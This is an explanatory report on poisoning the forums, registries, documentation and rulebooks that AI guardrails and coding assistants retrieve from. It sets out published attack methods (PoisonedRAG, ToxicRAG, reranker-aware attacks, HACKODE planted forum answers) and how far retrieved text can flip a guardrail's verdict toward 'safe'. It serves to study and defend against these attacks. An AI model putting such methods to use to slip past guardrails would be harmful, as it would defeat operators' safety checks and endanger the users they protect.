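# Poisoning the outside sources that AI guardrails consult

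## What is a guidance corpus, and why would a guardrail consult one?

A guardrail is a check around an AI model that can block, flag or revise what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what the model does. The simplest kind is a second model that labels a user's request, or the first model's draft answer, as safe or unsafe. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, give a guardrail more to inspect. The guardrail in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and the agent's replies, each before it takes effect. Some guardrails do more than approve or block. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has a guardrail that returns a short explanation when it blocks an action, and the agent then proposes something else. The guardrail in *Carolina Guide* (2026), a university policy assistant, corrects minor violations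 in a draft answer and rejects the draft for major ones.

Guardrails are usually part of a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, lookups and checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" slightly more narrowly, to mean an agent's tools and the code that combines them with the model. A scaffold can also look things up without a guardrail, as when a coding agent fetches a library's manual before writing code.

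A guidance corpus is any outside body of text or records that a guardrail or scaffold consults when it makes a decision, such as a forum, a list of published software, a manual or a rulebook. Many guardrails consult no corpus and work only from their training and a fixed set of instructions. A corpus is useful because the operator can change the guardrail's behaviour by editing the corpus, without retraining a model. But anyone else who can write to the corpus gains some of the same influence.

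### What fixed training misses

A model's weights stop changing when its developer stops training it, but the things a guardrail has to judge keep changing. Software flaws are a clear example. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had counted 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A guardrail whose training ended in January 2026 has no record of most of that year's entries. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, so the guardrail needs to know about far fewer than the full count, but it can't tell which ones from its old weights.

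New software causes similar trouble. Developers publish packages every day to package registries, which are public stores of installable software such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A checker that relies on memory alone cannot tell a package that appeared last week from a name that a model made up. Existing libraries also change. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026), in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, point out that maintainers retire unsafe functions while a model trained on older code keeps reproducing them. They built SOSecure for this reason, and it has a model revise its code using forum discussions.

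Policies change too. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared moderation systems on posts from the platform RedNotes, before and after a policy revision that changed the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts. It measured precision, the share of posts given a label that belong under it, averaged over four risk levels. A fine-tuned model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The researchers' own system, CaseLaw, looks up past decisions. They relabelled the affected cases in its library, and its precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. CaseLaw moderates what people post, so it is closely related to AI guardrails but not quite one itself.

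Looking things up was not enough by itself, though. Class-RAG, another system in the same test, also retrieves examples from an editable library, but its precision dropped from 79.5% to 66.0%. One plausible reason is that its last step is a fine-tuned model, which may keep the old policy in its weights whatever the library contains.

### One lookup, step by step

Class-RAG is the clearest published example of an AI guardrail with a guidance corpus. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built it at Meta to screen the prompts that people send to generative models. Its main library holds 7,050 example prompts, roughly half of them safe and half unsafe. Each has a label and a short explanation that another language model wrote.

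1. A user's request arrives at the guardrail.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers, so arranged that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search software compares that list with the stored ones for every example in the library.
3. The retriever passes on the closest matches: the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. These are the top-k entries, here with k = 4.
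4. The system writes the four examples, with their labels and explanations, into a single prompt together with the user's request.
5. A fine-tuned classifier processes that prompt and produces one word. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score on which the operator blocks the request or lets it through.

Fetching texts relevant to a request and putting them in the model's prompt is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, supply a compact notation. Let x be the request, Rₖ the retriever that picks k entries from a corpus D, T the function that joins request and entries into one prompt, and g the guardrail, which returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The verdict is then

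g(T(x, Rₖ(x))).

Developers usually test and protect g. An outsider who has no access to g or T may still be able to change D, and so change the value of the whole expression. In Class-RAG, only four of the 7,050 entries reach the classifier in any one lookup.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to show the benefits of the library, and it also shows how much the library can change a guardrail's performance. With the original library, their guardrail scored only 0.229 out of 1 on an unfamiliar set of prompts, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. They added examples from an outside library of 1,691 entries, without changing the model, and the score rose to 0.791. Some of the new examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts, so the gain is close to a best case. They say this kind of change takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.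 That speed is a strong argument for a guidance corpus when an operator has an urgent gap to close, but it also means that a bad edit can take effect just as fast.

Other designs drop some of the steps. CaseLaw has no prompt or final classifier, so the library entries determine the label directly. It retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases, and each one similar enough to the new post votes for its own label. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human. Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical cases could dominate a vote and amplify the annotators' mistakes, even when everyone involved is honest. A registry lookup is simpler still, because the system searches for one exact name and gets back either a record or nothing.

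### Four kinds of source

The sources differ most in who can add to them and in whether anyone looks at an addition before a system uses it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who reviews it | What a guardrail takes from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community forums | Anyone with an account | Other users, by votes, comments and edits after posting | Warnings about risky code, with reasons and alternatives |
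| Package registries | Anyone with an account | Mainly scanners, outside researchers and registry staff, often after publication | Whether a package exists, who published it and when |
| Documentation and public reference records | The publisher; on open projects, also outsiders whose changes a maintainer accepts | The publisher | How to use a product, what is out of date, which flaws are known |
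| Written policies and security rules | The operator's own staff or a supplier, sometimes with a model's help | The operator | The rule or precedent that applies |

Forums include debate, which the other sources mostly lack. A commenter on Stack Overflow, the large question-and-answer site for programmers, may explain why a piece of code is dangerous, and others can object. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn value this review but concede that answers can be incomplete, outdated or right only in a particular context. Registries, by contrast, hold short, exact records that a guardrail can check a name against instantly, but an entry shows only that somebody published something under that name.

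Documentation looks more authoritative because it has an identifiable publisher. Some websites now provide an llms.txt file, a simplified version of their documentation for AI agents. Public vulnerability records belong in the same group, but they have recently begun to receive less review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and product details to CVE entries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely score entries that the submitting organisation had already scored, which removes a routine second check on their severity.

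Written policies are the most closed of the four. *ShieldAgent* (2025) is a guardrail that checks each of an agent's actions against a structured set of safety rules, then returns a safe-or-unsafe flag, any rules the action broke and an explanation. An outsider would normally need to get past the operator's access controls to alter such rules. But rules can also be derived from public records. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model to condense 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes into security guidelines, which a code generator then consults. The generated code was both secure and working more often than with the next-best method, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Anyone who relies on such guidelines also relies on the public records behind them and on the model that summarised those records.

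### Poisoning and its neighbours

Poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful entries in a source so that a system will use them. NIST (2025) uses the word in an older, narrower sense. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning limits "poisoning attacks" to the training stage, where the attacker controls part of the training data or tampers with the model itself. It classifies corrupting a RAG system's knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, has a separate entry for this called *RAG Poisoning*, and the wider usage is now common.

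Bad training data changes a model's weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the effects. A bad entry in a source that a guardrail consults leaves the weights unchanged. It affects the guardrail only when a search retrieves it, and the risk ends once someone deletes the entry and any copies. A single forum post can do both kinds of harm if a guardrail retrieves it and a developer later collects it for training.

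Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model processes, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. It works because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A poisoned entry may contain such an instruction, often hidden from human readers, or it may only make a false claim, such as that a dangerous function is safe. MITRE describes content that may include false or misleading information and may also include prompt injections, and its entry on the data that agents' tools fetch, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, also covers both. A filter that searches retrieved text for suspicious commands will not catch a plain false statement, which a system can detect only if it has an independent way to check the facts.

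Sources also go bad without an attack. The National Vulnerability Database built up a large backlog of incomplete records from early 2024, and NIST has said it could not clear the backlog, partly because submissions kept rising. It decided to move the backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". A guardrail that looks up one of these records may find no severity score, and if its designers treated a missing score as a low one, it will let the flaw through. The verdict would be the same if an attacker had deleted the score. Cases of decay and honest error are therefore useful evidence of how much a system depends on its sources. They probably understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker can target the entry that matters.

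### Direct and indirect evidence

Class-RAG and ShieldAgent are guardrails, so a test that corrupted the library or rules of such a system would give direct evidence about the danger. Much of the published work concerns coding assistants, which consult the same forums, registries and documentation to write code. When a source misleads a coding assistant, that is indirect evidence about a guardrail that uses the same source. It shows that a false entry can get into the source and reach a model, and that a model can act on it. A guardrail might go wrong on the same entry more or less often, because its task is narrower. It may have other checks behind it, but it may also be the last check, whereas a person or a test may catch a coding assistant's mistake before it does harm.

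RESCUE falls on the indirect side because it is a code generator. The study by She and colleagues falls between the two. They tested real guardrail models, but the documents in their prompts were background material for the answering model, and the guardrail received them as part of what it had to judge rather than as advice.

Direct evidence about commercial products is harder to find, partly because companies disclose little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found no documented guardrails for nine of them.

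## How much can a retrieved text change a verdict or an answer?

Even harmless text can change a guardrail's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She et al.) tested five guardrail models. Three were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which the researchers prompted to do the same job. The added passages came from English Wikipedia and were not poisoned, so the results show how much verdicts change when no one is trying to change them.

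### Harmless passages

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks. For each query, a standard keyword search fetched the five best-matching passages from a corpus of about 27.9 million. Each guardrail then judged the query twice, once alone and once joined to its five passages. The two verdicts ought to agree, because an encyclopedia paragraph does not make a harmful request any safer. The researchers call a disagreement a flip. In the notation introduced earlier, where g is the guardrail, Rₖ the retriever and T the function that joins query and passages, the flip rate is

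FR = (number of queries x for which g(x) ≠ g(T(x, Rₖ(x)))) / (number of queries).

They also tested the models as output guardrails, on 54,179 answers from eight language models. Each guardrail judged the same answer twice, once with the retrieved passages included in the query and once without them.

Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, from about 3% for the least affected model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Output verdicts flipped in 8.4%. The flip rate is easy to compute because it needs no correct labels, but it counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. Every query was harmful, so "unsafe" was always the correct input verdict, and 72% of input flips changed it to "safe". The share of harmful queries that the guardrails missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers labelled 150 output flips by hand and found that 64% had made a correct verdict wrong.

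Most verdict flips already occur with one retrieved passage. As an output guardrail, the smaller gpt-oss model flipped its verdict in 12.4% of cases with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models' flip rates rose by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But extra passages did affect whether flips were for the better or worse. When Llama Guard 4 judged inputs, 55.1% of its flips were for the worse with one passage and 94.7% with ten.

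Random Wikipedia passages also caused flips, though somewhat fewer for most of the models. On 1,569 safe queries, the input guardrails flipped their verdicts about 14% of the time, but two thirds of those flips corrected a false alarm. She and colleagues suggest that ordinary informative text shifts verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query. If that's right, a poisoned entry meant to get a bad request approved has an advantage over one meant to get a good request blocked.

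One likely cause is dilution. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, counting strict and lenient settings separately, on short unsafe texts placed inside neutral Wikipedia text. As the length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average detection of the unsafe texts fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe text filled the same length, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so length alone explains the smaller part of the loss. Dilution is compatible with the finding that the first passage has most of the effect, because a harmful query is often a single sentence, and one Wikipedia passage of 1,000 characters or more already reduces it to a small share of the text.

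She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. The smaller one ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore any retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. But for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips went the wrong way.

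Chen, Wu and Hu had more success when they split the text into chunks and had the guardrail judge each one, which improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%. Splitting helps when the extra text is only clutter, but a guardrail that looks up advice has to process that advice together with the request. The guardrails in both experiments also had no instruction to rely on the added text. If a guardrail were built to follow its retrieved entries, its verdicts would probably change more.

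### Why one entry in a large corpus can be enough

A poisoned entry has to pass two tests. The retriever must pick it, and the model must then go along with it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(swayed, given retrieved).

An attack rarely succeeds unless the planted texts both reach the model's prompt and lead the model to give the false answer. In one comparison by Zou and colleagues, the planted texts filled every available slot in the prompt but contained no false answer, and only 3% of the attacks succeeded. Texts made with another method never reached the prompt, and 2% succeeded.

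The size of the corpus affects the success rate only through the formula's first factor, the chance that the entry is retrieved, and only if other entries compete for the same slots. Suppose a guardrail's corpus holds one million entries, the retriever passes on five (k = 5), and an attacker adds one entry. Suppose also that the retriever picks that entry in 80% of the lookups the attacker cares about, and that when it is one of the five, the guardrail gives the verdict the attacker wants half the time. The success rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%, even though the attacker added only about a millionth of the corpus.

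If the operator now adds nine million entries on unrelated subjects, the bad entry's share of the library falls to a ten-millionth, but the success rate stays at 40% because none of the new entries ranks in the top five. If the operator instead adds five good entries that match those requests more closely than the bad one does, the bad entry drops out of the top five and the success rate falls to zero. An attacker with five well-matched entries could push out genuine guidance in the same way. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement as a failure in its own right, because it happens before the model processes any retrieved text.

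The effect of a poisoned entry therefore depends partly on how the guardrail fills its slots. Class-RAG reserves two of its four slots for safe examples, so a harmful prompt falsely labeled "safe" can compete only for those two, and the classifier still receives two unsafe examples. In CaseLaw, one bad case counts as one of up to 16 votes. These limits follow from the designs, and an attacker who can add many entries would weaken both.

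### From five texts to one

Most published success rates for deliberate poisoning come from systems that answer factual questions. None of the attack studies below targeted a guardrail.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues added five texts per target question to a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, without access to the retriever or the answering model. The five texts made up about 0.0002% of the corpus but filled 96% of the top five retrieval slots. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. Across three datasets and eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Those models are now several generations old, and when the attacker's texts fill nearly every slot, little retrieved text is left to contradict them.

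Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reused the *PoisonedRAG* texts and varied their number. They put 100 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set, to a system built on Meta's Llama-3-8B, again with k = 5. With no poison, 17 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's chosen answer. The count rose to 60 with one poisoned passage per question and to 96 with five, so the first passage accounted for more than half of the total increase. In all 96 cases, at least one of the five passages could produce the attacker's answer by itself. A model almost nine times larger was only slightly more resistant, with counts of 57 for one passage and 95 for five.

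Later attacks are designed to use a single text. *DenialRAG* (2026) explains that an outsider may be able to edit one public paragraph, get one page indexed or change one internal entry, but can seldom place several coordinated documents. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CaseLaw's) reports the highest recent success rates for a single document. Against four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, its attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of target questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. When the team limited the older *PoisonedRAG* method to one text, it succeeded on only 22% to 46%.

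However, the corpora in that test were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed between 115 and 127 clean passages and added 100 poisoned ones, one for each target question, so nearly half of the corpus was poison. HotpotQA had 200 clean passages. MS-MARCO had 9,139, which is closer to a small real library, and the attack did worst there. On MS-MARCO, a poisoned document of any kind reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, yet one of the models gave the attacker's answer to 62%. By the two-factor formula, that model must have given the attacker's answer nearly every time poison was retrieved, so retrieval was the main obstacle. On Natural Questions, poison reached the top five every time. *ToxicRAG* also reports a test with up to 100,000 clean HotpotQA documents, in which the attack's success varied less with corpus size than an older method's did, but the test was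 run only once at each size.

Many production systems add a reranker, which the early studies left out. This second model compares each candidate passage with the question more closely and passes on only the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned rerankers on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks. Their retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. The table gives their results on 500 Natural Questions items with Llama-3-8B and five poisoned texts per question. CorruptRAG is an earlier attack, and the last two rows show the team's own attacks.

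| Attack | Slots filled, no reranker | Success, no reranker | Slots filled, with reranker | Success, with reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorruptRAG | 93% | 85.8% | 1% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 91% | 72.6% | 24% | 34.8% |
| New attack, attacker has no access to the reranker | 97% | 91.8% | 56% | 63.0% |
| New attack, attacker knows the reranker's parameters | 96% | 82.2% | 84% | 72.2% |

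With the reranker, attacks that fill a larger share of the slots succeed more often. Without it, every attack fills nearly all the slots, so differences in success come from how persuasive the texts are. The reranker almost eliminated CorruptRAG's success and halved PoisonedRAG's, and operators who already use one to improve search quality don't need to add anything to get this protection. It did much less against attacks designed with rerankers in mind. With a single poisoned text, the strongest version still succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items and 31.6% of MS-MARCO items.

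Splitting documents into chunks has a similar effect. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how closely poisoned documents matched their target question before and after chunking. For three older attacks, at the smallest chunk size tested, a document's best chunk typically kept only 30% to 34% of the whole document's match score. The researchers argue that earlier evaluations lacked realism because they mostly searched whole documents and used no reranker. But they also built an attack that survives both chunking and reranking, and its best chunk typically kept 81%. Operators adopted chunking and reranking to improve search. Both also offer some protection against poisoning, but much less against an attacker who expects them.

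### What the success rates leave out

All of these figures assume that the attacker has placed the text. *ToxicRAG* states that whether a real deployment would allow this is outside its scope. A fuller estimate would multiply the two factors by two more: the chance that the attacker can write to the source, and the chance that the entry is still there when the lookup happens. Both vary enormously between sources. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they consider conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A 90% success rate against an operator's written policy, which few outsiders can alter, may be a smaller risk than a 30% rate against an open forum.

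The researchers also chose the questions. Zou and colleagues drew theirs at random from questions with one short factual answer, and most later studies did much the same. Their results therefore describe the average question, though a real attacker would look for an easy one. *Confundo* (2026) points out that most methods also tailor the text to one exact wording and assume that the user will type it. *MIRAGE* (2025) drops that assumption and tests its attack on questions that the attacker has never had access to. Rewording seems to help the defender only a little. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased each question before the search, their strongest attack's success rate fell from 72.2% to 63.8%.

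The assumption that an attacker knows a request's exact wording may be more realistic for a guardrail than for a question-answering system, because the person who poisons the corpus may also be the one who later sends the request.

Scoring can inflate the rates too. Many studies count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong had another language model recheck their 60 one-passage successes on HotpotQA. It classified only 35 of the 100 answers as endorsing the attacker's claim, and nine more as uncertain. On Natural Questions the count fell from 64 to 42. Both corrected figures fall within the 22% to 46% that *ToxicRAG* reports for the same method with one text, also using a model as judge. For that attack, a third to two fifths is probably a better estimate than 60%. The correction may matter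 less when poisoned texts fill every retrieval slot. When Zou and colleagues checked their five-text results by hand, the human count was usually within about five points of the automatic one.

It is hard to say whether a guardrail would resist poisoning better or worse than these question-answering systems. An attacker must get a question-answering system to give one particular wrong answer out of many, whereas a guardrail that returns "safe" or "unsafe" has only one wrong verdict, and unrelated Wikipedia text is sometimes enough to produce it. But a guardrail fine-tuned for its task may rely less on what it retrieves, as Class-RAG's results after the RedNotes policy change suggested, which would give it some protection against a poisoned library.

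## What can a bad forum answer do to a check that relies on forum advice?

SOSecure is a guardrail that consults Stack Overflow discussions before it revises a model's code. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn describe it in enough detail to show where a bad answer could enter the process and what it could change. But they tested it only with ordinary posts, so the evidence about hostile posts comes from coding assistants and from attacks on human programmers.

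### From a warning to revised code

SOSecure runs after a model has written code. Its guidance corpus consists of Stack Overflow answers and their comments, filtered for security-related words such as "vulnerable" and "deprecated". Mukherjee and Hellendoorn explain in *SOSecure* (2025), a longer paper on the same system, that the corpus holds 43,338 answers about Python and 2,000 about C, all from a September 2024 copy of the site.

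In the main example, a user asks for a small web application that runs a command sent by a visitor. The model's code passes the visitor's text to the computer's command shell, using a Python option called shell=True. The shell gives certain characters special meaning, so a visitor can use them to add commands to the expected one, an attack known as command injection.

SOSecure searches its corpus for answers whose code shares the most words, such as function and setting names, with the new code. It retrieves the five best matches along with their comments. One comment warns that shell=True "opens the program to command injection vulnerabilities". SOSecure puts the retrieved answers and comments into a prompt with the new code and asks the model to review the code. The model then rewrites the code to split the visitor's text into separate words and run the command without the shell.

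Static analysis, which checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it, no longer flags the resulting code. The visitor can't attach extra commands any more, but the application still runs whatever program the visitor names. In a second sample with the same flaw and the same warning, the model went further and wrote code that accepts only commands from an approved list. The quoted comment doesn't mention such a list, so the idea probably came from the model.

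### How much the advice helps

For their largest test, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn took 240 pieces of Python code from real conversations between people and language models. Two static analysis tools had flagged every piece. They counted a flaw as fixed if static analysis no longer found it after the revision. SOSecure fixed 96.7% of the flaws. Without forum posts, the model fixed only 41.2% when it revised its code, and 45.8% when the prompt named the type of flaw. The model is GPT-4 in the 2026 paper but the smaller gpt-4o-mini in the longer one, which has the same results for SOSecure.

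These averages are weighted toward one type of flaw, code injection, which accounts for 188 of the 240 samples in the longer paper's breakdown. Subtracting the code injection results from the totals gives the results for the other 52.

| Method | Fixed, all 240 | Fixed, 188 code-injection flaws | Fixed, other 52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GPT-4 | 90 | 68 | 22 |
| GPT-4 with the flaw named | 110 | 66 | 44 |
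| SOSecure | 232 | 188 | 44 |

SOSecure did better than naming the flaw only on code injection. The two methods tied on everything else, although SOSecure wasn't told what the flaw was. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn's example of code injection is the debug mode of Flask, a popular Python web framework. Programmers use debug mode while developing an application, but on a public site it can let outsiders run code on the server. The fix is to change one setting, and Mukherjee and Hellendoorn say this pattern appeared in many samples. The 96.7% may therefore be largely due to one easy correction.

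Forum advice also helped on two smaller Python benchmarks, where the mix of flaws was more even. SOSecure fixed 71.7% and 91.3% of the flaws, compared with 58.5% and 69.6% when the prompt named the flaws instead. Static analysis found no new flaws in SOSecure's revisions. However, the researchers did not systematically test whether the programs still worked, and inspected only ten revised samples per dataset by hand.

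### What gets into the corpus

A thread can enter SOSecure's corpus if it discusses security and has at least one upvote, on either the answer or one of its comments. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn call this a minimal quality check and don't assume that upvoted advice is correct. They chose a low threshold because they think a language model can judge a post's relevance and validity better than a fixed filter can. But a single upvote admits the whole thread, even though it doesn't measure the quality of the other comments.

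In one case, SOSecure retrieved an outdated comment for a code sample that set up an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The comment recommended TLS version 1, which was a sensible replacement for a broken older protocol at the time but is now insecure itself. The revised code still allowed version 1. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn blame the comment, but the connection settings they print are the same before and after the revision, so the comment may have misled the model or may just have failed to help.

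Two of SOSecure's other failures involved no wrong advice. It left a weak method of storing passwords in one program and an unsafe way of accepting unknown servers in another, because none of the retrieved posts mentioned those problems. An attacker might get the same result without persuading the model of anything false, by using irrelevant posts to push the useful warning out of the top five. SOSecure would then do roughly as well as the model does unaided, which was 41.2% in the largest test.

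Because SOSecure uses a dated copy of the site, a hostile answer posted today cannot reach it until the operator updates the corpus, but neither can a correction to an old answer.

### Are posts advice or orders?

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn answer worries about bad posts by pointing out that SOSecure never inserts forum code directly into a program or treats any post as ground truth. Its prompt presents the posts as context, and the model can leave its code unchanged.

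Some of their examples support this, because the model did not follow retrieved threads that pointed towards a risky practice. A retrieved comment about Flask's debug mode praised it, calling the debugger "extremely useful", yet the model turned debug mode off. In another case, a retrieved answer described replacing a dangerous function with pickle, a Python data-storage tool with its own risks. The code under review already used pickle, and the model switched it to a safer format.

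In both cases, though, the model's training data almost certainly contained many warnings about debug mode and pickle. An operator adds forum advice mainly to cover flaws that the training data didn't, and for those flaws the model has little other information to contradict a false claim.

The debug mode result also suggests that the effect of a hostile post is hard to predict. Plain GPT-4 left 120 of the 188 code-injection flaws in place, while SOSecure fixed all of them, in some cases after retrieving a comment in favour of the risky setting. A post can apparently draw the model's attention to a line of code and trigger a change contrary to the post's advice, which helped the user in this case.

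Calling the posts advice probably gives only modest protection. When She and colleagues told guardrails to ignore retrieved documents, most changed their verdicts less often but still changed some. SOSecure instead prompts the model to take the posts into account.

A direct test would add false posts to the corpus, then count how many flaws survived and how many new ones appeared. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn report no such test. Their examples suggest, but do not establish, that a false post about a famous flaw would often fail and that one about a recent or obscure flaw would be more likely to succeed.

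### Planted answers and coding assistants

The closest published attack targeted coding assistants, so it is indirect evidence about guardrails. Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) describe the attack, HACKODE, in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*. They collected 35 programming questions from Stack Overflow that language models could not solve unaided, and prepared an answer to each that looked correct to a human reader. The attack succeeded if a model with that answer in its prompt wrote code containing a flaw the researchers had chosen, such as writing data past the end of the memory allotted for it.

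The attack succeeded an average of 84.29% of the time across four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, ranging from 77% for Llama 2 to 94% for CodeLlama, a version of Llama trained for programming. It succeeded more often against the two models specialised in code because the two general models sometimes replied in plain text without writing any code.

The attack succeeded less often under conditions the attacker had not prepared for. Zeng and colleagues tried each successful answer with five new combinations of user question and prompt, and the attack worked in 57.97% of these trials on average. It worked about half the time on compressed versions of the models, which companies often use to save money. Both figures exclude answers that failed in the first test.

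They also attacked a real coding assistant that normally fetches solutions from Stack Overflow. To avoid spreading harmful material, they put the planted answers on local web pages and had the assistant search those. The attack succeeded in 23 of 28 cases with one model and 23 of 33 with the other, an average success rate of 75.92%, but these cases too include only answers that had already worked once. Measured against all 35 questions, the rate is about 66% for both models.

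The test shows what can happen once a planted answer reaches the assistant, but not how often one would reach it, because the local pages had no voters or moderators and didn't compete with 36 million other answers. Zeng and colleagues expect planted answers to rank well on forums because the code in them works, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The models' age and size also limit the result. All four are several generations old, and the researchers left larger models and closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) for future work. The attacker also needs to obtain the victim's model or a close relative of it. The 84% success rate is therefore weak evidence about a guardrail that runs on a current commercial model. It may be better evidence about guardrails built on small open models, which are attractive because a check has to run on every request and small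 models cost less to run.

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn count on other users to flag bad forum guidance over time. HACKODE weakens this part of the case for forum advice, because human reviewers would have little reason to flag an answer that looks correct to them.

### Malicious answers on real forums

Attackers have already used forum answers to spread malware, although the known victims were people rather than AI guardrails. In May 2024, the software security company Sonatype found a malicious package called pytoileur on PyPI. It installed Windows programs that could spy on users and steal from their cryptocurrency accounts. According to Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign*, a Stack Overflow account about two days old recommended the package to people who had asked for help with unrelated coding errors.

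Sonatype counted 264 downloads in the day or so before it warned PyPI's administrators, but did not say how many came through Stack Overflow. CyberMaterial's *Malicious Python Package Targets Crypto* reports that Stack Overflow suspended the account and removed its posts.

A second case that summer was better disguised. Gelb and Zornstein, in *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims’ Crypto Wallets*, describe an answer on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The answer was detailed, seemed helpful and appeared in a thread with thousands of views, and it referred readers to a malicious package aimed at users of the Solana cryptocurrency platform. The researchers, who work for the security company Checkmarx, contacted one victim and learned that the thief had emptied that person's Solana wallet. On another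 victim's computer, the built-in Windows virus scanner reported no threats while the malware was active.

A suspicious reader could have spotted the pytoileur answers, since they came from a new account and didn't address the questions. The second answer had far fewer warning signs, and a retriever would probably have ranked it higher because it was relevant to its thread. Neither case shows that an AI system followed the advice. But Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a fake Solana programming interface that criminals have since used to target AI coding assistants too.

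Sonatype found pytoileur because its automated scanner flagged the package, and its staff noticed the forum posts afterwards. An answer that only recommends an unsafe setting contains no malicious package for a scanner to flag, yet SOSecure looks up this kind of advice.

### Do votes identify good advice?

Without a malware scanner, a forum relies mainly on votes, comments and moderators, but votes are a poor guide to security. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) found that insecure answers on Stack Overflow had higher scores and more views than secure ones. Of 536 accepted answers, which the person asking had marked as the solution, 239 (45%) were insecure, as were 26 of 72 posts (36%) by "trusted users" with at least 20,000 reputation points.

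These results are old and concern honest mistakes, but neither an accepted mark nor a high reputation reliably separated safe answers from unsafe ones, and both are harder to get than a single upvote. Insecure answers were also copied more, with an average of 3.8 near-identical answers per group, compared with 3.0 for secure ones. These copies could take several of a retriever's five slots, and a model might treat the repetition as agreement between independent experts.

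A high score may also reflect something other than approval of the code. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) examined security-related code that had ended up in Android applications. Insecure answers with a security warning scored significantly higher than those without one, which the researchers regarded as the reverse of what the community should do. Voters may have been rewarding the warning, or popular answers may attract more people who notice problems. SOSecure handles this better than a system that ranks answers by score, because it retrieves the comments along with the answer.

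Votes can also influence one another. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier research in which, once the person asking had accepted an answer, users favoured it in their votes, even over answers that had previously scored as well or better. Ten upvotes may therefore reflect far fewer than ten independent judgements. The paper also cites work suggesting that the voting system may be open to manipulation.

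An operator could require more votes than SOSecure does, but this would also exclude new and specialised warnings, because few people have seen them. Written objections are probably more useful than scores, because a comment that explains why code is dangerous gives the model a reason it can check against the code.

### Fewer people to do the reviewing

People have to be active on a forum to write objections, and Stack Overflow has lost most of its new activity. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014. The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

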